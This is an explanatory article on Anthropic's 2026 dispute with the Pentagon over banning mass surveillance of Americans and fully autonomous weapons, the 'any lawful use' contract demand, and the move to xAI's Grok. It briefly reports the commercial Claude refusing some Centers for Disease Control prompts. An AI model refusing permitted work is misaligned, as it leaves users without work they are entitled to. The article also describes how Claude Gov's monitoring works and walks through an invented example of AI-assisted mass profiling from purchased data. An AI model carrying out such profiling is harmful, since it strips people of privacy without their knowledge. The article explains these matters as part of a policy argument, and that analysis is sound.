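# Anthropic's refusal over surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon's agreement with xAI to use Grok

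## How commercial AI models came to be used on US military networks

In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to drop its bans on the US military using its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human taking part in the decision. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Four days before that order, reports had appeared that the military had signed an agreement to run Grok, a rival model from Elon Musk's company xAI, on its classified systems. It is disputed whether the refusal opened the way for xAI and whether the government acted lawfully. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the government had illegally retaliated against a critic. In September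 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the government by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which concerned a separate exclusion of Claude under a different statute.

Congress gave the Department of Defense its name in 1949. Since an executive order of September 2025, the department has called itself the Department of War, and most of the court papers use that name. It is also known as "the Pentagon", after its headquarters.

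### The companies and the officials

Seven former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written and spoken at length about the dangers of AI. The company launched Claude, a large language model, in March 2023, according to its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). A large language model learns patterns from an enormous body of text and uses them to write, answer questions and analyse documents. With the right tools, it can also act for its user, for instance by running code or carrying out a long task with little supervision. These models make mistakes, and they can give different answers to the same question because they sample from probabilities rather than follow fixed rules.

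Grok is the same sort of system, and Musk has built it into X, the social network he also owns. By September 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) referred to the company behind Grok as SpaceXAI. The other two suppliers are OpenAI and Google, whose model is Gemini.

Secretary Pete Hegseth heads the Pentagon. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, negotiated with Anthropic, exchanging emails and draft contract language with Amodei between December 2025 and March 2026. Palantir, a software company that works for the military and the intelligence agencies, made Claude available on classified systems through its platform. The Pentagon was therefore often using Claude under a contract with Palantir, which had agreed to Anthropic's usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with the model.

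### What a model needs before it can run on a military network

Most of the Pentagon's work is unclassified. A person familiar with OpenAI's military business told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this work consists largely of routine documents in personnel, logistics and contracting. The military uses classified networks, which hold secret information, to analyse intelligence, develop weapons and run operations. Few people on an unclassified network are in a position to conduct surveillance or develop weapons, so the distinction matters to an argument about either. In Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*, a source said people on unclassified networks would use the models to make their PowerPoint slides a little faster, not to develop autonomous weapons.

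Before a commercial model can run on a classified network, the company, the cloud service and the model itself all need approval.

A company needs a facility security clearance to support classified projects. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, the Pentagon body that vets contractors, gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance. The vetting took 18 months, and the two restrictions were in force throughout, as the California district court noted.

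The cloud service needs a security authorisation. FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, is the government-wide scheme for approving cloud products, and High is its strictest tier. The Pentagon also has its own scale of Impact Levels. Levels 4 and 5 cover controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. Level 6 covers classified data up to one step below top secret (SiliconANGLE, 2024). Top-secret clouds come under a separate intelligence-agency directive, according to *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* (Phillips, 2025).

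Each time Anthropic supplies a new version of Claude, the cloud providers and the Pentagon run their own security tests and evaluations before anyone may use it in operations. The evaluators give the model prompts that mimic real tasks and compare its answers with those of earlier baselines and of people. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises this work; it only responds to feedback and requests. Once the Pentagon has deployed the model, Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see what users type into it. No one can patch Claude like ordinary software. Changing it means training a replacement, which goes through the same tests.

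A supplier can therefore sign an agreement for classified use with much of this still to do. The news of February 2026 often makes a signed contract look like a working system.

### Claude's route onto classified networks

Anthropic began in 2023 to build the partnerships and seek the approvals that government work requires. It dates its support for the military to June 2024, in a statement by Anthropic on Hegseth's threats, and describes itself there as the first frontier AI company to put models on the government's classified networks. ("Frontier" is the industry's word for the most advanced models and the companies that make them.)

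The best-documented step came in November 2024, when Anthropic and Palantir announced that US intelligence and defence agencies could use Claude 3 and 3.5 inside Palantir's AI platform, on computing supplied by Amazon. The companies said agencies could use Claude to process large amounts of data, spot patterns, review documents and help officials make decisions under time pressure. Palantir had already done the security work and held Impact Level 6 accreditation for the environment the platform ran in. Claude therefore reached secret-level systems about seven months before it received its own authorisation, at FedRAMP High and Impact Levels 4 and 5, in June 2025.

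From March 2025 the Pentagon also had Claude Gov, a set of Claude models for national security users, again through partners' platforms. Anthropic announced the models in June, saying that agencies at the highest level of US national security already had them and that only people working in classified environments could use them. A person familiar with the product said in Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) that the models could operate in top-secret settings.

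Anthropic trained Claude Gov to refuse less often than the commercial Claude when a user gives it classified material, and to work better with intelligence documents, cybersecurity data and the languages that agencies care about. The Pentagon's usage policy was also looser. By January 2026 it allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, among other things, while keeping the two restrictions. The commercial Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt. The monitor cannot interrupt the model, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

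Claude Gov and the commercial Claude model are easy to confuse, and they have been confused in the legal argument. The D.C. Circuit gave weight to occasions on which Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it from doing what government users asked. The incident that the government's lawyers raised repeatedly in California involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model. The model refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. That incident is weak evidence of how Claude Gov behaved on military networks. The California district court found that, outside the talks over usage restrictions, Anthropic had received only positive feedback from its government customers about Claude's performance.

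### The agreements of July 2025

Anthropic had no direct agreement with the Pentagon's central AI office, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), until the summer of 2025. On 14 July, the office announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (CDAO, 2025). *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* (Breaking Defense, 2025) reports that OpenAI had received its award a month earlier.

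The awards followed a gradual change of mind at the Pentagon. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the Pentagon set up Task Force Lima, which studied the new technology for almost 18 months before endorsing further investment. By 2025 the office preferred buying commercial models to having defence contractors build special ones, and it wanted agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out a task as well as describe how to do it. The four contracts would be worth $800 million in total if the Pentagon took up every option, which it had not promised to do. Breaking Defense compared that sum with the Pentagon's annual budget of roughly $1 trillion and the $40 billion that OpenAI alone had raised from investors that March.

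Under a two-year agreement, Anthropic said it would work with the Pentagon to find where advanced AI could help most, then build working prototypes fine-tuned (given further training) on the Pentagon's data. The $200 million was the most the Pentagon could pay Anthropic under the agreement. In August, Anthropic also agreed with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, to offer Claude to all three branches of government.

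Claude was already on classified networks before the July agreement, through Palantir and Amazon. Google, OpenAI and xAI held awards with the same ceiling as Anthropic's, but seven months later all three were still operating only in unclassified environments (Klepper, Ott and Toropin, 2026, *Hegseth to meet with Anthropic CEO as safe AI principles collide*). Anthropic was ahead of them because of its earlier work with contractors and Claude Gov.

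### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon then set out to give its whole workforce access to AI. On 9 December 2025 it launched GenAI.mil, an internal platform that offers commercial models to civilian staff, contractors and military personnel (War Department, 2025). A unit in Michael's office built it. Everything on it is approved for controlled unclassified information at Impact Level 5, so the platform is unclassified. Gemini was the first model available, and Google Cloud (2025) put the intended audience at 3 million people.

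When GenAI.mil launched, staff found a pop-up on their screens with the words "I want YOU to use AI" and a link, and people in at least one Army office wondered whether it was a cyberattack, according to a DefenseScoop report recounted by Quiroz-Gutierrez. A memo from Hegseth resolved the confusion by telling every member of the department to log in and start using the platform immediately. By the end of August 2026, it had 1.7 million users.

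GenAI.mil offered only Gemini for about its first eight months. Hegseth said in January 2026 that Grok would join the platform, and OpenAI said the same of ChatGPT in early February. Lopez reported in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, for the Pentagon's own news service, that the two models went live together on 31 August 2026. The earlier announcements have led some accounts to wrongly treat both as part of GenAI.mil by the time of the dispute.

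GenAI.mil, a platform for unclassified work, never included Claude. Anthropic and the Pentagon had begun discussing a version of Claude for it in the fall of 2025, before the launch, and their dispute over terms grew out of those talks. The dispute then spread to Claude's use on every Pentagon system.

### Which models ran where in early February 2026

By early February 2026, Claude was the only model in use on the Pentagon's classified systems, where it was available through Palantir. The Pentagon used ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok on unclassified systems. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* reported that the companies behind those three models had all agreed to lift their safeguards for ordinary users when the models did Pentagon work. That was probably a small concession while the work was mostly office paperwork.

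At least on paper, OpenAI's models were also available on classified systems before the dispute became public, so the claim that Claude was the only model there needs some care. Phillips, a Microsoft vice president, wrote that the Pentagon had authorised OpenAI's models on Microsoft's secret-level government cloud in February 2025, and that authorisation for the top-secret cloud had come earlier that year. He named Palantir among the early adopters of the service on both clouds. A much newer OpenAI model was available on both by 15 January 2026, according to Microsoft's *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure* (2026).

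Claude was probably the only leading model in established use on the Pentagon's classified systems, though Anthropic's own complaint said only that it was "reportedly" the sole frontier model there. OpenAI's models were authorised but probably had no comparable role. Authorisation alone does not show that the Pentagon relied on them, and an OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that moving into classified work would require a new or modified agreement. No similar authorisation or use is on record for Grok. The Pentagon was by then negotiating with OpenAI, Google and xAI to bring their models onto classified networks, and it insisted that they allow every lawful use on both classified and unclassified systems. A senior official told Axios that only one of the three had agreed to that.

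## What Anthropic refused to allow, and why

Anthropic let the Pentagon use Claude for most military and intelligence work. Its usage policy for that work always banned two uses, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded as "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". In the court papers, "lethal autonomous warfare" means using Claude in fully autonomous weapons. The D.C. Circuit described such a use as Claude identifying an object as a military target, determining that the object met the criteria for an attack, and launching the strike on its own.

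The policy still allowed many military uses. The Pentagon could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, collect some kinds of intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), published on 26 February, also listed operational planning and simulation among existing uses. In it, Amodei supported lawful spying on foreign targets and called partially autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy. He acknowledged that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence. Under Anthropic's terms, Claude could help officers plan an attack as long as people took part in the decision to strike.

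### Three layers of restriction

The two bans, which Amodei's statement calls "safeguards", were terms in a contract, not features of the software. Anthropic also restricts Claude through training and monitoring. The versions for national security users differed from the commercial model in their contract terms, training and monitoring.

| Layer | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and to refuse some tasks, such as making biological or nuclear weapons | Safety training with different guardrails, so that the model handles classified material the commercial version might refuse |
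| Monitoring | Safeguards detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene | A monitor records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, and it cannot intervene |
| Usage policy | The standard list of banned uses | A shorter list, which always included the two restrictions |

Anthropic trains Claude on a written "constitution", a set of principles that includes respect for privacy and political freedom. Such training might lead a model to refuse a request that the contract also bans, and the judges later disagreed about how much this should worry the Pentagon. The usage policy, by contrast, binds the customer and has no effect on the software. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic concedes that it had no means of enforcing the policy on the Pentagon's systems.

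This weakens both sides' positions. If a Pentagon office had used Claude to compile files on Americans, Anthropic would probably have found out only through a leak or from the Pentagon itself, so the ban offered the public limited protection. But a supplier that cannot see or stop a use also cannot shut the model off in the middle of a battle. Because the restrictions were contractual, a rival such as xAI could satisfy the Pentagon on this point by signing different terms, without building a different kind of model.

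### What the law says about watching Americans

US law restricts the government most tightly when the government compels someone to hand over information. Under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, an agency needs a warrant, court order or subpoena to demand certain data from communications and cloud-computing companies. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act regulates several kinds of surveillance and physical search. The Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches, also applies. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government needed a warrant to obtain seven days of a person's phone location records.

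The law treats buying the same kind of information differently. Data brokers compile records from phone apps, websites, credit bureaus and public files, and sell them to anyone who pays. The most detailed account of the resulting gap is *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) filed in support of Anthropic. Both groups campaign against government surveillance, so their reading of the law is partisan, but much of their evidence comes from government documents.

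The 1986 act does not cover brokers, and the Pentagon says the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act does not cover its purchases either. Its 2016 manual allows it to intentionally collect "publicly available" information about Americans if officials reasonably believe that a Pentagon function requires it, and counts anything on sale to the public as publicly available. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, regards *Carpenter* as a narrow decision that does not address purchases.

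The agency acts on that view. It acknowledged in a January 2021 memo that it had been buying location data from phones in the United States for two and a half years. It kept the data in a separate database, which analysts could search with only internal approval. Other parts of the Pentagon have bought records that can reveal which websites people visit. Military customers also bought location data that a broker had gathered through a weather app, popular Muslim prayer and dating apps, and others.

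Americans' messages also reach the government through foreign surveillance. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies target foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The agencies have nearly 300,000 such targets and collect hundreds of millions of communications a year, including messages between targets and Americans. They keep these messages for years and search them without a warrant.

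### How lawful steps can add up to mass profiling

The following example and its numbers are invented. Suppose a Pentagon office protects military bases from foreign spies and wants to know who spends time near the bases.

1. The office buys a year of location records from a broker, covering 5 million phones in the regions around the bases. It has not demanded anything from a phone company, so the Stored Communications Act does not apply.
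2. The records carry no names. An AI model works out where each phone spends its nights and its working hours, then matches those addresses to property records and to consumer files that the office has also bought. Most of the phones now have a name attached.
3. The office buys web-browsing records and gathers public social media posts. The model links them to the same people.
4. The model writes a one-page profile of each person, with their home, employer, habits and regular companions, and flags anyone whose routine changes.

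The Pentagon interprets the law as requiring no warrant for any step. The office began by asking about spies and now has files on 5 million people, nearly all of them unconnected to espionage.

Before AI, this would have required too much labour to be feasible. If an analyst needed four hours for each profile, the job would take 20 million hours, or a year's work for about 10,000 people. If a model needed one minute per profile, 1,000 copies running at once would finish in three and a half days.

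The example is weakest where it relies on the Pentagon's reading, because a court might extend *Carpenter* to purchased data. The justices in that case worried about databases that cover everyone and let the government look back in time, and the office's purchase fits that description well. A Pentagon lawyer might also object that nobody needs 5 million profiles to protect a few bases. But the lawyer would be applying an internal rule in private, and the people in the files would be unlikely to find out and sue.

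### The surveillance argument

Anthropic's case rests on Amodei's view that AI-driven mass surveillance is legal, to the extent that it is, only because the law has not caught up with the technology. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may be harmless on its own, but AI can automatically assemble them into a comprehensive picture of every person's life. Amodei pointed out that the intelligence agencies have acknowledged that buying these records raises privacy concerns, and that members of Congress from both parties oppose it.

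Amodei had described the political danger a month earlier in a long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that a government might be able to generate a complete list of everyone who disagrees with it, and that AI could detect pockets of disloyalty and stamp them out before they grew. He called for "bright red lines" against such abuses within democracies.

Anthropic also had a technical reason. Amodei told Michael by email that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The ACLU and CDT raise the related problem of error, noting that police in the United States are known to have wrongly arrested at least 12 people after face recognition software misidentified them. Face recognition is a different technology from Claude, but a government that relied on machine-written profiles would run a similar risk with far more people.

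Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, responded in writing that the military "has no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans" and that such surveillance is illegal (O'Brien, 2026, *Former General sees Pentagon painting ‘bullseye’ on Anthropic*).

If mass surveillance is illegal, a contract that allows only lawful uses already forbids it, and Anthropic's ban adds nothing. That argument holds only if both sides mean the same thing by the term. Tapping everyone's phone without a warrant would be illegal. Another method is to buy everyone's location history and have a model sort through it, and the Pentagon's own intelligence agency considers the main step, the purchase, lawful. Parnell did not say whether he counted buying and analyzing such data as mass surveillance.

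The government has also stretched the meaning of "lawful" in the past. For nearly a decade the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, collected records of virtually every phone call to, from or within the United States. The statute covered records "relevant" to foreign intelligence investigations, and the government had secretly interpreted "relevant" to include almost all call records. A contract for lawful uses would have allowed the agency to use a supplier's model on those records for as long as that interpretation stood.

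Anthropic's position has weaknesses. Amodei did not say in his statement how many people a search must cover before it counts as "mass" surveillance. The New York Times reported that Anthropic had not objected to the use of Claude on material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which may include the Section 702 messages. The ACLU and CDT supported Anthropic but wrote that this raised important questions about where it had drawn its line. The limit also protects only Americans, although profiling millions of people elsewhere would be just as intrusive. And if the problem is an outdated law, the remedy is a new law, because an agency can get around a ban in one company's contract by using another company's model.

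### What Pentagon policy says about autonomous weapons

The core US rules on autonomous weapons are in a Pentagon policy, *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It took effect on 25 January 2023, replacing a 2012 version, and was in force throughout the dispute. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the 2012 version defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by a human operator".

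The directive sets conditions on autonomous weapons. When it was released, a Pentagon official said that it does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon, Breaking Defense reported. A 2023 Department of Defense article explains that senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before the military develops and fields it, unless the weapon falls under a specific exemption. This review is in addition to the testing that every weapon undergoes. Senator Ruben Gallego summarised the technical requirements in a letter that appears in DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The weapon must function as intended, operate within a limited area, allow people to terminate its operation, and withstand an enemy's attempts to manipulate it.

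A fully autonomous weapon that passed the review would therefore comply with Pentagon policy, and the Pentagon can rewrite that policy without asking Congress. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. No new version was publicly known by early December, about three months after the deadline, so the 2023 text is probably still in force. In his letter, Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth what would offset the risks of a revision that sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force.

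In June, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The provision was then only a proposal, but it suggests that its supporters did not think existing law and policy ensured this.

### The reliability argument

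Amodei said that today's frontier models are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, and that Anthropic would not knowingly supply a product that endangered American troops and civilians. He did not say that such weapons are wrong in principle. He added that they could not be relied on to exercise the critical judgement that trained soldiers show, and that the guardrails they would need do not yet exist. Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make the models more reliable, but by his account the Pentagon did not accept.

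A model can be right nearly all the time and still be unfit for this job. Suppose that a weapon's sensors pick up 10,000 objects, of which 10 are hostile, and that the model classifies 99% of each kind correctly. These numbers are an illustration and do not measure Claude. The model would raise the alarm for about 10 hostile objects and for 1% of the other 9,990, or about 100. Only about one in eleven alarms would be genuine, so a weapon that fired at every alarm would mostly hit objects that were not hostile.

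The result depends heavily on how rare the hostile objects are and on how accurate the model is.

| Hostile objects among 10,000 | Accuracy on both kinds | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | about 10 | about 100 | 9% |
| 10 | 99.9% | about 10 | about 10 | 50% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 4,950 | 50 | 99% |

The last row might correspond to a front line, where half of what moves is the enemy. The first row is closer to a city or a busy shipping lane.

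The calculation leaves out a lot, some of which favours the weapon. The weapon's designers could require a second sensor to confirm each alarm. If the second check were also 99% accurate and its errors were independent of the first's, the 100 false alarms would fall to about one. The calculation also doesn't account for the harm of missing a real threat, which might kill the soldiers the weapon was protecting, or for how often a person would make the same mistakes.

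Other omissions count against the weapon. An enemy will try to fool it. Identical copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes, so one flaw could cause many wrong strikes at once. Correctly identifying an enemy soldier is also not enough to justify a strike, because the soldier may be surrendering.

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, agreed with Anthropic on this point. O'Brien quotes him calling the company's limits "reasonable" and saying that large language models are not ready for national security settings, least of all for fully autonomous weapons. His view carries some weight because he once led Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. In 2018 he was on the other side of a similar dispute, when Google's staff protested against the company's work on Maven.

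Parnell also wrote that the Pentagon did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. O'Brien notes that neither Parnell nor other officials had explained in detail how they wanted to use the technology.

In September 2026, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which is to begin operating by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command's job is to expand the use of drones and other unmanned systems, which people can control remotely, so its creation does not show that Parnell's statement was false. But it does mean that more will depend on a directive that the Pentagon is free to loosen.

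Anthropic's supporters could fairly ask why the Pentagon fought so hard against a written ban if it wanted neither use. But accepting the ban would concede that a supplier may set limits beyond the law, and other suppliers could then ask for their own. The Pentagon could also change its mind during a war.

The reliability argument will not last forever either, because Amodei based it on what models can do "today", and they are improving quickly. The Pentagon can also judge reliability for itself, since it tests every new version of Claude and its own directive requires more testing for autonomous weapons. If models become reliable enough, Anthropic will have to rely on its claim that such weapons need human judgement and proper oversight, which is harder to settle by testing.

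### Grey areas and exceptions

Pentagon officials also objected that both categories have wide grey areas. They had a good point about weapons. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues that even the broader term "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning, and that people routinely confuse the narrower categories.

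Suppose Claude sifts drone footage, ranks possible targets and recommends strikes, and an officer approves each strike after a five-second glance. Amodei's definition covers weapons that "take humans out of the loop entirely", so Anthropic's ban would seem to allow this, even though the officer adds very little to the decision. CSIS argues for treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. On that view, the software that selects the targets matters as much as the drone that carries the explosive.

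Exceptions to the bans also caused a dispute. Michael told the California district court that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to seek an exception. He described this as Anthropic demanding "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Anthropic denies ever seeking such a role, and the court found no evidence that it had tried to restrict operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

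The two accounts are closer than they sound. As Michael describes it, the approval role was an offer to relax the rules on request. A company making that offer may well think it is being flexible, but to a commander, having to call a private company for permission during an operation looks like a veto.

A second incident added to the same fear. Michael said that an unnamed Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in a military operation while talking to a company that supplied software for the operation. The D.C. Circuit treated the episode as a dispute over whether the contract allowed that use, one that left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. The California court found that the government's evidence showed neither what the executive's concern was nor that Anthropic had done anything to stop the use. Before the Pentagon imposed any penalty, Amodei told it that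 Anthropic had no objection. The episode is weak evidence of interference, but it shows how a loosely worded limit can worry a customer.

### Who should set the limits

The underlying disagreement was about who should have authority over how the military uses AI. Parnell wrote that the Pentagon would not let "ANY company dictate the terms" on which it makes operational decisions. In a March 2026 memo, Michael objected that Anthropic's terms would restrict the Pentagon more than the law does. Voters elect the president and Congress, who control the military, but nobody elected Amodei. If a private supplier can forbid a use that Congress has allowed, it is making part of the country's defence policy, and the problem grows when only a few companies make the best models.

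Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, "not private companies", makes military decisions, and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he argued that a company may decide what it is willing to sell. In an email to Michael on 15 January, he said the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave and fail, and were not meant to second-guess the Pentagon's expertise in running operations.

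That second answer is stronger for weapons than for surveillance, because a manufacturer can reasonably warn that its product is not safe for a certain job. Anthropic's main objection to mass surveillance is that it might work too well, and an AI company has no special expertise in how much privacy a democracy should protect. Its view on that question is political, and it is as free to hold it as anyone else.

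Elected representatives had decided very little, which also weakens the appeal to elected government. Congress had neither authorised nor banned the use of AI to profile people from purchased data, and the main rule on autonomous weapons was the Pentagon's own. In practice, an "any lawful use" clause leaves many of the hard questions to officials and lawyers in the executive branch. The ACLU and CDT point out that these lawyers often work in secret, and that the government regularly gets lawsuits over its surveillance dismissed because the plaintiffs cannot prove they were watched. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* adds that the order establishing the clause implied that the Pentagon would reassess its earlier restraints.

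But a usage policy is no more permanent than a Pentagon directive. Anthropic wrote its own limits, had already loosened many of them for national security customers, and agreed during the talks to drop most of the rest. Only its convictions and reputation would have stopped it from dropping the last two.

Both sides agreed that the Pentagon could switch to another supplier. Amodei offered more than once to help it move from Claude, and Anthropic never argued in court that the Pentagon had to remain a customer.

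## The contract talks over "any lawful use"

Anthropic says the Pentagon used Claude Gov for about six months without objecting to the two restrictions. By its account, the Pentagon first insisted on "all lawful uses" of Claude in September 2025, when the two sides began discussing a version for GenAI.mil. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dates the demand less precisely, to the fall of 2025. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove every usage restriction, for the Pentagon's contractors and subcontractors as well as its own staff.

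Unlike a usage policy, an any-lawful-use clause commits the supplier in advance to every use the law allows. The range of permitted uses can therefore grow after the supplier signs. If Congress later legalises a practice, or government lawyers decide that it was always legal, the supplier has already agreed to it.

Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two. It kept the one on fully autonomous weapons because it considered Claude too unreliable for them, and the one on mass surveillance because it considered existing law too weak to prevent it. Michael thought a supplier had no right to make such exceptions. Fortune (2026) quotes him saying that an AI company cannot sell to the Pentagon and not let it "do Department of War things".

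The argument began over GenAI.mil, an unclassified platform that staff use mostly for office work. But by January 2026, Hegseth was describing it as a way to put leading models in the hands of 3 million people "at all classification levels". Any terms that Anthropic accepted for office work would probably have applied to Claude on the classified networks too.

Relations with the Trump administration were already poor. Albergotti (2026), in *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift*, writes that Anthropic had angered the White House by lobbying against a bill that would stop states from regulating AI. In September 2025, the month of the Pentagon's demand, officials were also annoyed that Anthropic had refused to make exceptions to its rules for contractors working with federal law enforcement agencies, who wanted them for several tasks, including surveillance of US citizens.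 Nothing on record shows that this quarrel caused the Pentagon's demand, but officials in Washington had seen Anthropic apply its surveillance rule to a government customer.

### The missile question

Michael and Amodei began exchanging emails on 4 December 2025. At a meeting that day, according to Michael, Anthropic said the Pentagon would have to call the company for exceptions. The remark was probably part of a conversation about missiles that became public in late February.

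Albergotti (2026) reported in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* that Michael put a hypothetical question to Amodei in early December. He asked whether Anthropic would refuse, because of its ban on autonomous weapons, to help if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and its models could help stop them. People familiar with the administration said Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack, which outraged Michael. People familiar with Anthropic's side said the company had offered to exempt missile defence from the ban. A spokesman called the administration's version "patently false" and said every draft of Anthropic's contract language had allowed missile defence and similar uses. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*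 (2026) also found that the two sides gave starkly different accounts.

Michael's question about missile defence was difficult for Anthropic. Defences against fast missiles may have to fire before a person has time to weigh the decision, so a strict ban on fully autonomous weapons would cover some systems that almost everyone wants. Anthropic therefore needed an exception, which the Pentagon disliked granting. Michael wrote in one email that there was "no distinction in our world" between defensive and offensive weapons. He had a point, since a battery that shoots down missiles can usually shoot down aircraft too. But a contract can permit missile defence by name without defining defensive weapons in general, and if Anthropic's drafts did this, the company had answered his question.

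They did not answer the broader objection. "You can't lead tactical ops by exception," a Pentagon official told Albergotti. Negotiators can write exceptions only for situations they anticipate. In any other situation, an officer who wanted to stay within the contract would have to ask Anthropic, and an intercontinental missile takes only about half an hour to arrive. If nobody at Anthropic answered, or its lawyers wanted to discuss the request, the delay would have the same effect as a refusal, which is why the Pentagon called the arrangement a veto.

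The word exaggerates Anthropic's power, since the company could neither see nor stop the Pentagon's use of Claude. An officer who went ahead without permission would have broken a contract, but the software would have kept running unless the model refused the task. The restriction could still have stopped people from acting, though. Palantir had agreed to Anthropic's policy, and its staff might have hesitated to help with a use that broke it. Albergotti reported that military planners feared relying on a company like Palantir and then learning mid-operation that they could no longer use its product.

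Michael gave written accounts of the remark months later. On 2 March 2026, in the memo justifying the penalties against Anthropic, he wrote that the company had demanded an "approval role" and was seeking an "operational veto". He did not explain the basis for the "approval role" claim until 24 March, when he cited the December meeting in a court declaration.

### Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January

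Hegseth turned the demand into policy on 9 January 2026. He issued three memoranda on AI, data and innovation that day and gave a speech about them on 12 January, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight. The memorandum that mattered to Anthropic was a six-page AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). In a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He ordered officials to put standard "any lawful use" language into any contract through which the Pentagon buys AI services, and gave them 180 days, until 8 July, to do it.

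Defense One (2026) reported that Hegseth had given this job to Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. But the memorandum assigns it to the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, who oversees purchasing.

Hegseth's order made no exception for small contracts, unclassified work or harmless tasks, so the clause applies to software that drafts personnel forms as well as software that helps choose targets. It also seems to cover contracts with middlemen, such as the Palantir contract under which the Pentagon often used Claude, because the order applies to contracts "through which" the Pentagon buys AI services. Hegseth did not say whether officials had to reopen existing contracts or could wait until they came up for renewal. He also did not define "lawful" or say who would settle a disagreement about it.

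Until Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January, "all lawful uses" was a negotiating position, and Michael could have traded some of it away. Afterwards, any contract that kept Anthropic's two restrictions would have gone against a written order from the defense secretary. If the Pentagon had exempted Anthropic, it would also have found it hard to refuse the same exemption to OpenAI, Google or xAI, which were all negotiating over classified work. The memorandum named no company, but Anthropic was the supplier known to be holding out. In the speech three days later, Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars", which Albergotti described as a veiled reference to Anthropic.

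Other parts of the memorandum made a compromise less likely. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting a model to behave as people intend, so he was accepting as policy some of the unreliability that worried Amodei. He also wanted new models in use within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time for testing.

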